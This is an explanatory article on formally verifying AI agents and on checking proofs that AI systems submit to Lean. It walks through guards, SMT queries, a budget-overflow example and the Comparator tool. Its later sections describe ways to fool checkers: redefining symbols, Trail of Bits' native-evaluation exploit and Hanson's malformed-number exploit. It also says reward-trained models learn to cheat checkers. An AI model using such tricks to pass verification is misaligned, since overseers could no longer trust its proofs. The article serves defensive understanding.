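# Formal verification of AI agents with sandboxed theorem provers: what can and cannot be guaranteed

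## Proofs, provers, agents and sandboxes

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise description of what it must and must not do. Developers of critical software have used proofs for more than half a century, and the best-known recent success is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose C code researchers proved correct in 2009. Several groups now apply the same methods to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can send messages, change records and spend money. A language model's behaviour is hard to predict, and a proof that held whatever the model did would make predicting it unnecessary. What such a proof guarantees depends on the exact property proved, the object it was proved about, and the assumptions it relies on.

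### Agents and tool calls

A language model by itself only produces text. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for taking actions. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses each step as it runs, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. This freedom makes agents useful, but it also means there is no list of steps to inspect beforehand, so a guarantee about an agent has to cover whatever sequence of actions the model chooses.

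An agent starts each action with a tool call, a structured request for one operation, such as a payment or a file read. The developer first describes every tool to the model. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, the description includes a name and a schema that lists the tool's arguments and their types. The model then emits a request with the tool's name and values for its arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which produces either another request or a final answer.

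A developer can put a program called a guard between a tool request and its execution to allow or deny each call. For web search and a few other tools, however, Anthropic's own servers run the operation, and the result usually exists before the developer's program sees the request. A guard inside that program then cannot block those calls in time.

A schema can reject some bad requests, such as a payment whose amount is a word, but it cannot determine whether a payment is permitted. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guard written in the prover Lean, starts from the observation that a well-formed call may still be forbidden because of the state of an account or something the agent did ten steps earlier.

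### Specifications, tests and proofs

A specification is a statement in a formal language of what a system must or must not do. For example, "the total of all payments never exceeds 100" can serve as a specification once somebody has written it in symbols. "Be careful with the company's money" is too vague, because no program could decide whether a given run complies. A policy is a specification of which tool calls are allowed in which circumstances.

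A small example is the easiest way to see what a proof adds to a test. In *Lean*, the notes of an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) use a program that combines the verdicts of several access rules into one. The program reads a list of verdicts, each "allow" or "deny", from the front. If it reaches a "deny", it stops and returns "deny". If it reaches an "allow", it drops that entry and continues with the rest. The specification is that any list containing a "deny" yields "deny".

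A tester can try only some of the possible lists, because there are more than a billion different lists of thirty verdicts and the input can be any length. The proof instead uses a short induction on lists that contain a "deny". If the front entry is "deny", the program answers "deny" at once. If it is "allow", the program drops it, leaving a shorter list that still contains the "deny". The list cannot keep getting shorter forever, so the program eventually reaches a "deny" and stops there. The argument does not depend on the list's length, so it covers every length.

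The same example shows what a proof leaves open. In the code as Freer and Subramanian print it, the empty list also yields "deny". The program reduces a list of only "allow" entries to the empty list, so that list yields "deny" too, and the program never allows anything. The theorem is true and its proof is valid, but the specification only covers when the program must deny, so a program that always denies satisfies it. A single test on a list whose only entry is "allow" would have exposed the problem.

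Serious projects therefore use both proofs and tests. Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, has a production version of 15,700 lines in the programming language Rust and a model of 1,700 lines in Lean, with 5,700 lines of proofs. According to Freer and Subramanian, work on the Lean model revealed four bugs that testing had missed. Amazon still runs 100 million tests a night to compare the Rust program with the Lean model, because a proof about the model applies to the Rust program only where the two agree.

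Tests also rest on an assumption, which people seldom write down. In *BP*, a paper on the fine print of security proofs, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) discuss fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for memory errors. A clean result gives assurance about the program in use only if the program never enters a state that the fuzzing did not visit. They judge that any non-trivial program has a vanishingly small probability of staying within the visited states.

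### Proof assistants, automated provers and kernels

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program that checks definitions, statements and proofs written by people in a formal language. Well-known examples are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Lean is also a programming language, so a program, its specification and the proof that the program meets the specification can be written in the same notation and kept in one file. Users usually call tactics, small programs that build parts of a proof, rather than write out every logical step. A tactic might split a claim into cases or simplify an equation. Users also build on existing theorems from libraries such as Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics for Lean, which held 266,437 theorems in March 2026.

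An automated prover searches for a proof or a counterexample by itself. The main kind here is the SMT solver, which handles logic combined with arithmetic and data types. Given the claim "if x is greater than 5, then 2x is greater than 11", it looks for a value of x that makes the claim false. No whole number does, since x must be at least 6, but the fraction 5.2 does, so the user has to specify what kind of number x is. Solvers save much labour, but an answer of "no counterexample exists" without a proof to check is only as reliable as the solver, which is a large program. The seL4 team uses two solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, in the step from C code to binary code, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that these give less assurance than the proof assistants Isabelle/HOL and HOL4.

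The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that alone decides whether a finished proof establishes the stated theorem. It does not search for proofs. Lean's reference kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, and independent checkers can recheck the same proofs. A kernel must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. According to the Lean manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks every tactic's result. The source of a proof does not affect whether it is valid. A hybrid prover combines a learned model or automated prover that finds proofs with a separate checker that accepts or rejects them.

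### Two places for a learned model, two uses for a sandbox

A language model may be the agent whose actions someone wants to restrict, or the part of a hybrid prover that searches for proofs. Mistakes are much more harmful in the first role. A model searching for proofs can be wrong 999 times out of 1,000 and waste only computation, because the prover's kernel rejects the failed attempts. An agent's wrong output can send a payment to the wrong person or delete a file unless something blocks the action first.

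A system can contain both an agent and a prover without the agent using the prover. In Sankar and colleagues' design, the agent sends ordinary tool calls, which the guard treats as untrusted data. The agent writes no Lean code, proofs or rules. Lean checks the proofs about the guard once, when the developers build the policy, and after that the guard computes a verdict for each call. Because the proofs are about the guard, they would stay valid if the developers replaced the language model with a worse one.

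A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and network connections the code inside can reach. Running an agent in one limits the damage its actions can do, which is why Anthropic recommends extensive testing of agents in sandboxes. It is poorly suited to enforcing finer rules, such as a limit on payment size, because a sandbox that allows connections to a payment service lets through a payment of 70 as easily as a payment of 7.

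A file containing a Lean proof includes programs called tactics, which Lean runs to construct the proof. The Lean manual warns that such code can perform arbitrary actions, so a hostile file can take over the machine that checks it. Anyone who accepts proofs from strangers or from an AI system therefore has reason to run the prover in a sandbox.

### The form of a guarantee

Every guarantee from formal verification has the same form: if the trusted base is correct and the model of the system is accurate, then the system satisfies specification S.

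A formal guarantee consists of a model, a specification S, a proof that the model satisfies S, and a trusted base. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, not a language model. The trusted base is everything that the proof does not check but that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

For rules about what may happen in a single run, a few symbols make the logic explicit. Let R be the set of runs that the real system can produce, M the set of runs that the model contains, and S the set of runs that comply with the specification. The proof establishes

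M ⊆ S,

that is, every run in the model complies. An accurate model is one that leaves out nothing the real system can do:

R ⊆ M.

Together, M ⊆ S and R ⊆ M imply that R ⊆ S, so every real run complies. Mathematical proof establishes only M ⊆ S. R ⊆ M is a claim about the world, so inspection, measurement and tests must support it.

Murray and van Oorschot illustrate the difference with row-hammer, an attack that changes a cell of computer memory without writing to it. Proofs about software normally assume that only a write to a cell can change it. A successful row-hammer attack breaks a verified system even though the proof is still correct about its model.

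Even experts can find specifications hard to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand the main seL4 theorem and what it means for the system well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

The trusted base of seL4 is unusually well documented. seL4's developers list about 340 lines of ARM assembly code, some 1,200 lines of startup code, the hardware, and the prover. They also list assumptions about how memory and attached devices behave, which could equally count as questions about the model, so the border between model and trusted base is not sharp. The proof removes about 7,500 lines of C from the code that a reviewer has to worry about. The developers consider the proof the part least likely to fail, and they advise anyone with doubts to question the assumptions.

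Guarantees about agents also consist of conditions and a conclusion. Sankar and colleagues state that an agent cannot cause a change that the policy denies if the guard's information faithfully reflects the real state of the environment and every consequential tool call passes through the guard. Their guarantee is relative to the policy as people have reviewed it, and it does not extend to the language model's reasoning. Comparator, a tool for checking untrusted proofs, has a guarantee of the same form in its instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Its conditions include a correct kernel and a sandbox that the submitted code cannot escape.

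### The purchasing agent

According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, agents already shop for goods. Suppose a company gives one a budget of 100 units. The agent has spent 60 and now proposes a payment of 70. (The numbers come from an example in Sankar and colleagues.) Write L for the limit, s for the amount already spent and a for the amount of the proposed payment, all of them whole numbers of zero or more. The policy allows a payment exactly when

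s + a ≤ L.

Here L = 100, s = 60 and a = 70. The policy denies the call because s + a = 130, which exceeds L. The largest payment it would allow at this point is 40.

Nobody needs a theorem prover to compare 130 with 100. The comparison settles one call, whereas the company wants to know something about the whole run. If the agent makes payments a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, the specification is that

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ L for every n,

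where n counts the payments made so far. This is a claim about every sequence of payments that any agent might attempt, in any order, and no amount of testing can exhaust those. The table sets out what each part of a guarantee would consist of for this agent, with one way in which each could fail.

| Part | For the purchasing agent | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Spending starts at 0, and each payment of a adds exactly a | The bank adds a fee to the charge |
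| Specification | Total payments never exceed 100 | The company meant 100 per month |
| Proof | An argument that a guard with the rule s + a ≤ L keeps every possible run within the limit | The argument skips a case, and nobody runs it through a kernel |
| Trusted base | The kernel, the software that runs the guard, and the record from which the guard reads s | The record shows 20 when the agent has spent 60 |

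## How hybrid provers find and check proofs

A hybrid prover has one part that searches for a proof and another that checks it. A language model, an SMT solver or both can do the searching, and their mistakes only waste time.

### From statement to verdict

The purchasing agent's guard adds each payment to a running total. If a payment could lower that total, the agent could win back budget it had already used, so the company wants a proof that the total never falls. In Lean the statement is

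```
theorem spent_never_falls (s a : Int) (h : 0 ≤ a) : s ≤ s + a
```

Here s is the amount spent and a is the payment, both integers, and h labels the assumption that a is not negative. The claim comes after the last colon.

A language model receives the claim and the assumptions and replies with a tactic. It might propose *omega*, a tactic for sums and comparisons of integers, or it might name a library theorem to apply. Lean runs the tactic. If it fails, the model gets an error message and tries something else. If it succeeds, it either finishes the proof or leaves smaller claims, for which the model proposes further tactics. Once no claims remain, the tactics have produced a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole argument. With the library theorem, that term is short:

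```
fun s a h => Int.le_add_of_nonneg_right h
```

The theorem named in it states that adding a non-negative number to an integer never makes the integer smaller.

Lean treats every statement as a type, in the programmer's sense, and every proof as an expression of that type. The kernel then checks the term by working out its type and comparing that type with the statement. The library theorem requires a number that is not negative, and h proves that a is not negative. With s and a filled in, the theorem's conclusion is s ≤ s + a, which matches the claim, so the kernel accepts the proof. *Omega* would have built a longer term, which the kernel would have checked in the same way.

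AlphaProof, an early system of this kind, searched over possible proof steps in Lean, and Google DeepMind (2024) used each verified proof to train the model further. Newer coding agents often write a whole proof into a file, compile it and fix the errors. For a large theorem, they also split the proof into pieces. In August 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude began writing a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s. The work was divided into "cards", each containing one theorem statement, and a proof once the system had accepted it. The finished work has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.

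### Why an unreliable searcher does no harm

Language models write fluent arguments, which can make errors such as a wrong sign hard to notice. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers without Lean code.

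The kernel checks only the proof term against the statement, so earlier failed attempts don't affect the result. A sound kernel rejects every attempted proof of a false statement, however many a model submits, which is why developers can let a model guess on a huge scale. By contrast, if a human or machine referee wrongly accepted one bad proof in a hundred, a model that submitted a thousand bad proofs of a false statement would get about ten accepted. The referee's approval would therefore become less reliable as the model searched more.

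The argument depends on the kernel being sound, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026. The argument also covers only the proof. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a system in which tools translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, and AI provers then prove the translated code correct. The paper says that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof. That is right, but the kernel does not check the original Rust code. If the translation misrepresents that code, the theorem is still valid, but it describes a different program.

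### The budget rule as an SMT query

Suppose the developer had forgotten the assumption that payments are not negative. The Lean statement would then be false, and the language model could propose tactics for a week without learning why they all fail. An SMT solver is more useful here. It answers the question of whether any values make a set of formulas true together. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are built-in rules for things such as integers and arrays.)

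To prove a claim with a solver, a developer asks for a violation of it. The guard allows a payment if spent + amount ≤ 100. With s′ for the total after the payment, a violation of "spent never falls" has to satisfy three conditions:

s + a ≤ 100, s′ = s + a, s′ < s.

The solver finds that the conditions are satisfiable and returns values such as s = 60, a = −50 and s′ = 10. The guard would allow this negative payment because 10 is below the limit. It would then record 10 units as spent and allow a payment of 90. If the shop had ignored the negative request, the agent would have spent 150 units in all.

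A schema that only requires the amount to be an integer lets −50 through, which anyone who thinks of payments as positive could easily overlook. The developer adds a ≥ 0 to the guard's rule and to the query. This fourth condition contradicts the third, since s + a can be smaller than s only if a is negative. The solver now reports that the conditions are unsatisfiable, which means that no values of s and a violate the claim.

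This proof is about mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but a program usually stores a number in a fixed number of bits. Eight bits can represent the integers from −128 to 127, and on many systems a sum above 127 wraps around to the negative end. If the agent has spent 60 and asks to pay 70, the true sum is 130, but the eight-bit result is 130 − 256 = −126. Since −126 ≤ 100, the guard allows a payment it should block, and the recorded total falls from 60 to −126 even though the payment is positive. With 32 bits, the same overflow requires a payment of more than two billion, which an honest buyer would never make but a manipulated agent might request.

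SMT solvers have a theory of fixed-width integers, usually called bit-vectors, which includes the wrap-around. If the developer uses it, the solver finds the overflow. One repair is to test a ≤ 100 − s instead. As long as s stays between 0 and 100, the subtraction cannot overflow, and 70 ≤ 40 is false. The two tests are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, so a proof over ordinary integers does not show that one of them is unsafe.

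### Certificates and hammers

A solver's report of a violation is easy to check, because anyone can put −50 into the formulas and see that they hold. A report that no violation exists gives the user no values to try, so the user either trusts the solver or has it produce a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a simpler program can check.

The certificate for the repaired budget rule is short. For integers, s + a < s is equivalent to s + a + 1 ≤ s. Adding 0 ≤ a gives s + a + 1 ≤ s + a, and hence 1 ≤ 0, a contradiction. The certificate only has to list the two inequalities and the instruction to add them. Realistic problems need far longer certificates, sometimes with millions of steps, but checking them is still routine, even though finding the right combination may take a long time. A proof assistant can turn a certificate into a proof term for its kernel, or run a checker that has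 already been proved correct.

Without a certificate, the solver becomes part of the trusted base. The trusted base then includes the code that simplifies the formulas before the search, the search procedure and its shortcuts, and the compiler that built the solver. The seL4 project accepts this when it verifies the step from C to binary code.

Relying on a certificate also means trusting the program that translates a claim about software, or a statement in a proof assistant, into the solver's formulas. If that program drops a condition, the certificate can be valid but prove a different claim from the original.

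A hammer deals with this problem inside a proof assistant. The best known is Isabelle's Sledgehammer. When a user is stuck on a claim, the hammer picks perhaps a few hundred library facts that look relevant, translates them and the claim into the languages of several automated provers, and runs those provers in parallel. If one of them reports success using, say, five of the facts, the hammer uses a smaller prover inside the proof assistant to try to prove the original claim from those five facts, in steps that the kernel checks. If this fails, the user has no theorem, even though the outside prover reported success. A bug in the translation or in the outside prover can therefore waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted. However, the hammer sometimes loses a correct proof because it cannot rebuild it.

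Another weakness of solvers, which matters more for software than for single theorems, is that small edits to a program can break its proof. This can happen even when the edited program is still correct, because the edit can change the solver's search so that it no longer finds a proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created the solver Z3, started Lean in 2013 to join automated and interactive proving. In its slides on that history, Lean (2026) credits Z3 with catching thousands of defects at Microsoft but describes proofs of whole programs as "too brittle" for this reason.

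### Proved, refuted, unknown

An attempt to prove a statement can end in three ways. The statement is proved when the kernel accepts a proof of it, or when a trusted solver finds that no violation exists. It is refuted when the system finds a counterexample or a proof of its negation. Otherwise its status is unknown. This happens when the solver runs out of time or memory, the language model produces no new approaches, or the kernel rejects a proof term, which shows only that the term is not a proof of the statement.

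Some failures would remain even without a time limit. A solver can in principle always reach an answer about sums and comparisons of integers, as in the budget rule. But no algorithm can settle every formula that multiplies unknown integers together. And in any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted.

When a strong prover fails on a claim that looks easy, that is a reason to search for a counterexample, but not to record the claim as false. The Riemann hypothesis went without an accepted proof from 1859 until November 2026, and the failure to prove it in that time never refuted it.

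### AlphaProof Code and Signal

The largest software result of 2026 concerns Signal, the encrypted messaging app. On 10 November, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a group of AI agents. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections "down to machine instructions".

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes proofs about a small command-line program, not the whole Signal app. The program is linked with libsignal, Signal's reference library, and compiled for AArch64, a common processor design. The proofs cover how two people set up a session and exchange messages, but they leave out key generation and do not extend to the whole library. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, they rely on contracts and assumptions for low-level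 cryptographic components, so the guarantee no longer holds if one of those components breaks its contract.

Within that scope, the theorems cover the confidentiality and authenticity of messages against attackers with ordinary computers, the secrecy of old messages after a key is stolen, and the return of secrecy some time after a compromise. A separate proof, in a more abstract model of cryptography, covers the secrecy of the opening handshake against an attacker with a future quantum computer.

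A proof about source code doesn't rule out errors that a compiler adds. Verifying the compiled binary removes the compiler from the trusted base and replaces it with a mathematical description of the processor. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* splits the Lean code into about 1.2 million lines on the protocol and 5.3 million on the match between the binary's instructions and the model of the machine. The total agrees with the 6.5 million in EconoTimes, although the summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's own announcement gives only "over three million".

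The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. That is short enough for people to read, and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification. The agents also flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. This review is important despite covering so little of the code, because agents also drafted the Lean definitions of the processor's instructions. If a definition didn't match the real processor, the kernel would still accept proofs based on it.

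The team also restored two long-fixed bugs in test copies of the program. For each faulty version, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that it violates a security theorem. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the version secure, which could also happen with a correct program.

The whole effort took four weeks, which Kohli and Chaudhuri compare with the years such work has taken expert teams. However, UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, citing Ars Technica, reports that Signal's earlier verification work made the analysis faster. It also reports that DeepMind did not disclose the cost.

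### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood family, have real part 1/2. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It was a Lean library of about 17 million lines, with no conventional paper for a referee to work through. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that, by Alpöge's own account, the proof uses methods outside his field that he does not yet fully understand.

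A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted definition of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to rely on Alpöge's or Claude's wording. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the library proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the export, which contains no code that could tamper with them. Two of these checkers have been formally proven never to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent.

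The statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the log kept by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland still listed that run as unfinished on 22 November. The discrepancy matters little because several other checkers accepted the export.

Finding the proof took much longer than checking it. Alpöge's search ran from 6 October to 16 November. In Sutherland's tests, as HeadTopics reports them, one checker took about 28 minutes to check the exported proof and another took a little over three. A third stopped on five of the 175,187 files because it reached a limit on computing steps. This left the five files undecided rather than refuted, and the checker accepted them all when Sutherland raised the limit.

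Compiling such a library, which means running all its tactics to build the proof terms, takes far more computing resources than checking the finished export. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat proof. He succeeded on a computer Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Why software is harder

It is much easier to know what the Riemann proof guarantees than what the Signal proof does, even though the Riemann proof is more than twice as long and settled a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer for generations.

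Mathematical objects are whatever their definitions make them. The zeta function in Mathlib does not stand for some physical device that might behave differently, so nobody has to ask whether the model leaves out something the real system can do. For Signal that question arises for every processor instruction, and again for the operating system and the attacker. The statement is longer as well. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines on top of a library that many people use and inspect, whereas Signal needed thousands of lines written for the purpose. (Mathematics does not always escape this. Buzzard mentions a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked all of them carefully.)

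Software also changes. Unlike a theorem about the zeta function, which stays true, a proof about libsignal covers only the release it was written for. When a new release comes out, the developers have to repair the old proof or find another.

The search may be easier for software, because proofs about programs tend to be long and full of cases but rarely need a new idea, which suits language models. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes agents that proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. Theorems with proofs of under 100 lines made up more than half of the total, and only 14 proofs ran past 500. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents working in parallel moved CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, to Lean in six weeks, though they had an existing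 proof to work from. As proofs get cheaper, more of the remaining work is writing the specification and describing the machine correctly.

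## Checking proofs from an untrusted source

A sound kernel can safely check a proof term from anyone, because a term is only data. An AI prover usually delivers a Lean source file instead, and Lean has to run parts of that file to obtain the term. Malicious code in the file can attack the machine, interfere with the check or change what the theorem means. In 2026 researchers also found several flaws in the kernels themselves, often with the help of AI models.

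### What happens when Lean builds a file

Lean turns source text into kernel terms in a step called elaboration, which expands notation, works out what each name refers to and runs the tactics. Users can change almost all of this step. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a wager between two formal-methods practitioners who sign as Max and Thomas, gives the example of "theorem", an ordinary command. A file can replace the code behind it, so a line that begins with "theorem" might do something else. Verso, Lean's documentation system, changes how Lean reads text in a similar way for legitimate reasons. Elaboration code can also read and write files, and some code runs as soon as another file imports it. If hostile code alters the Lean installation, later checks on that machine can't be trusted.

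Suppose the company with the purchasing agent asks an AI system to prove `spent_never_falls`, the theorem that a payment never lowers the recorded total. The system could return a file that redefines the symbol ≤ so that s ≤ s + a becomes a trivial claim unrelated to budgets. The theorem would still look exactly as the company wrote it, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof, because it is valid under the new definition. A different hostile file might leave ≤ alone and use a low-level function to add the theorem to Lean's list of established results without giving the kernel any proof to check.

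### Honest and malicious proofs

Lean's manual classes proof attempts as honest or malicious, depending on the author's intent. An honest attempt is meant to produce a valid proof. It may contain mistakes and buggy tactics, but no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. A malicious attempt is intended to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

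Caution is warranted even if a language model intends nothing, because developers often train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward whenever the checker accepts its proof. The reward is the same for a valid proof and for a trick that the checker fails to catch, so a model that stumbles on a trick learns to use it again. Max argues that this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat. He adds that some of the kernel bugs OpenAI reported in 2026 may have been found this way rather than through a deliberate search.

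If the kernel has a flaw, every further attempt is another chance to hit it, and the reward tells the model when it has.

### Lean's ladder of checks

The manual describes a series of checks, each of which guards against more than the one before.

The simplest test in Lean is to look for the two blue check marks that the editor shows beside a theorem. They mean that the kernel has accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Building the file without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. This is enough for everyday work, where the usual problem is an unfinished case or a faulty tactic. However, a theorem still gets the check marks if it relies on an earlier lemma whose proof is `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

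The `#print axioms` command exposes such gaps by listing every axiom, or unproved assumption, that a theorem relies on, either directly or through other results. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, which are harmless. A `sorry` anywhere in the chain appears as an additional axiom, as does any assumption the author added, such as "no payment exceeds 10".

The list also shows whether a proof uses native evaluation, in which Lean compiles a calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the result as a fact. This is much faster than calculating inside the kernel, but it adds the compiler to the trusted base, along with any library functions that have a separate compiled version. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits exploited a flaw in one such function to give Fermat's Last Theorem a very short "proof" with blue check marks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the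 margin* describes how this text-handling function, on an extreme input, returned one result by its logical definition and a different one when compiled. Two different values for the same expression are a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The kernel was not at fault, and the axiom list contained an extra entry for the native calculation. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days after it.

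The next check is lean4checker, a tool that takes the compiled files from a Lean build and sends every declaration in them through the kernel again. This catches the tactic that added a theorem without a proof. It also catches some errors in Lean's own bookkeeping, for example when Lean processes several proofs at once. But lean4checker loads the compiled files directly into memory without checking that they are well formed.

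In January 2026, Hanson's *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* showed how to make Lean's kernel accept a false theorem. His file placed a malformed number in memory, in a form that ordinary Lean code never produces, and the kernel's fast arithmetic then gave contradictory answers about it. The false theorem passed lean4checker, and its axiom list showed only a standard axiom. It also passed SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submission with a target file. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the judges of several proof websites use this tool, including one that offers bounties for theorems, which were in play money at the time. SafeVerify's maintainer published a fix within six hours.

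Comparator, the strictest check on the ladder, rejected Hanson's file. Comparator's developer, Henrik Böving, commented in the same thread that everyday Lean takes shortcuts for speed, on the assumption that "its user is kind and well intended". He considers the resulting weaknesses systemic and probably impossible to remove, and thinks other proof assistants have similar ones. Lean's current manual recommends Comparator whenever a proof might be malicious.

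### Comparator step by step

The organisation that develops Lean built Comparator for AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI systems. The user begins by writing a challenge file in an environment they trust. For the purchasing agent, the file could contain one line:

```
theorem spent_never_falls (s a : Int) (h : 0 ≤ a) : s ≤ s + a := sorry
```

The prover returns a solution file that has the same theorem with an actual proof in place of `sorry`. The user also lists the theorems to check and the axioms that the proof may use. Reservoir's *Comparator* gives the steps that follow:

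1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox. Code inside can read the whole file system, but it can write only to the project's build directory and to /dev, the directory through which Linux programs reach devices.
2. It exports the compiled challenge to a plain data format, in a sandbox that no longer allows writing to the build directory.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
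4. It compares the two exports. Every definition that the theorem's statement uses has to be the same in both, including the built-in ones that have a special meaning to the kernel.
5. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It replays the solution in Lean's official kernel. The user can also have nanoda check it, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the language Rust.

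A solution that redefines ≤ fails at step 4, because its exported statement refers to a different relation than the challenge does. A solution that relies on `sorry` or native evaluation fails at step 5, unless the user has permitted the corresponding axiom.

The plain format separates Comparator from the weaker tools. An exported file lists declarations in the kernel's language and contains no executable code. The solution's code runs only inside the sandbox, and the kernel later reads the export in a separate process. Hanson's trick failed because exporting the malformed number as text turned it into an ordinary number, and the kernel then rejected the proof built on it.

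*Export format*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, explains that the exporter need not be trusted. If it garbles a proof, the kernel will most likely reject the result, and any garbled version the kernel accepts is still a valid proof. A garbled statement is more dangerous, because Comparator would find no difference if the exporter made the same mistake in both files. External checkers can print the exported statement in readable form so a person can compare it with the intended one.

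Comparator also supports challenges that leave a definition for the solver to fill in. A solver can sometimes satisfy these trivially, so someone has to review the definition separately.

### What Comparator assumes

If Comparator accepts a solution, the theorem's statement matches the one in the challenge file, its proof uses no forbidden axioms, and the kernel has accepted the proof. According to Reservoir's instructions, this guarantee depends on six assumptions.

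Two of the conditions concern where the files come from. The user must control or trust the challenge, all of its imports and the build settings. The user must also not have compiled the solution, or any other hostile file, beforehand, since that file could have rewritten the challenge. This second condition is easy to break by accident, because Lean's editor elaborates a file to display it properly. Opening an AI system's proof in the editor just to read it therefore runs its code.

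The other four concern the software. The exporter and the sandboxing tool landrun have to be installed where Comparator can find them. Landrun has to work correctly, and the solution must not exploit a bug to escape the sandbox. The user must not run Comparator from a privileged account. The Lean kernel has to be correct, unless the user has also switched on a second kernel, nanoda, in which case at least one of the two has to be correct.

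Using landrun adds the operating system and hardware to the trusted base. The recommended command includes a restriction to guard against a known vulnerability in landrun. A cautious user can avoid relying on landrun by obtaining the compiled solution another way, such as from a separate machine. Comparator then does not rebuild it.

The manual also lists the assumptions that Lean's logic is sound, that Comparator's code works and that the challenge contains no mistakes. A person can check the challenge for `spent_never_falls` in a minute. But when a theorem is about a real payment system and relies on pages of definitions, the assumption that the challenge is correct could easily be the weakest of all.

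### Flaws in the kernels in 2026

Lean has a statement called `False`, which should have no proof. A proof of `False` could be used to prove any other statement, including that a faulty guard never overspends. People who look for flaws in a kernel therefore try to make it accept a proof of `False`.

Stérin reported that early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model guided by experts, found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The experts did not give the model equal hints for the two systems, so the counts do not show that Lean's kernel was sounder than Rocq's. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

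In July, Patrick Hulin, with the help of the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, found that Lean's kernel accepted certain declarations containing loose variables (issue #14484). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) rightly plays down the danger, because the attack works only if hostile code runs in the same process as the kernel, and such code has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator keeps the solution's code out of that process, so the bug did not affect it.

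On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have tried to prove it for almost a century. Kumar's file contained no `sorry` and no extra axioms, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a flaw in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of `False` (issue #14576). Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

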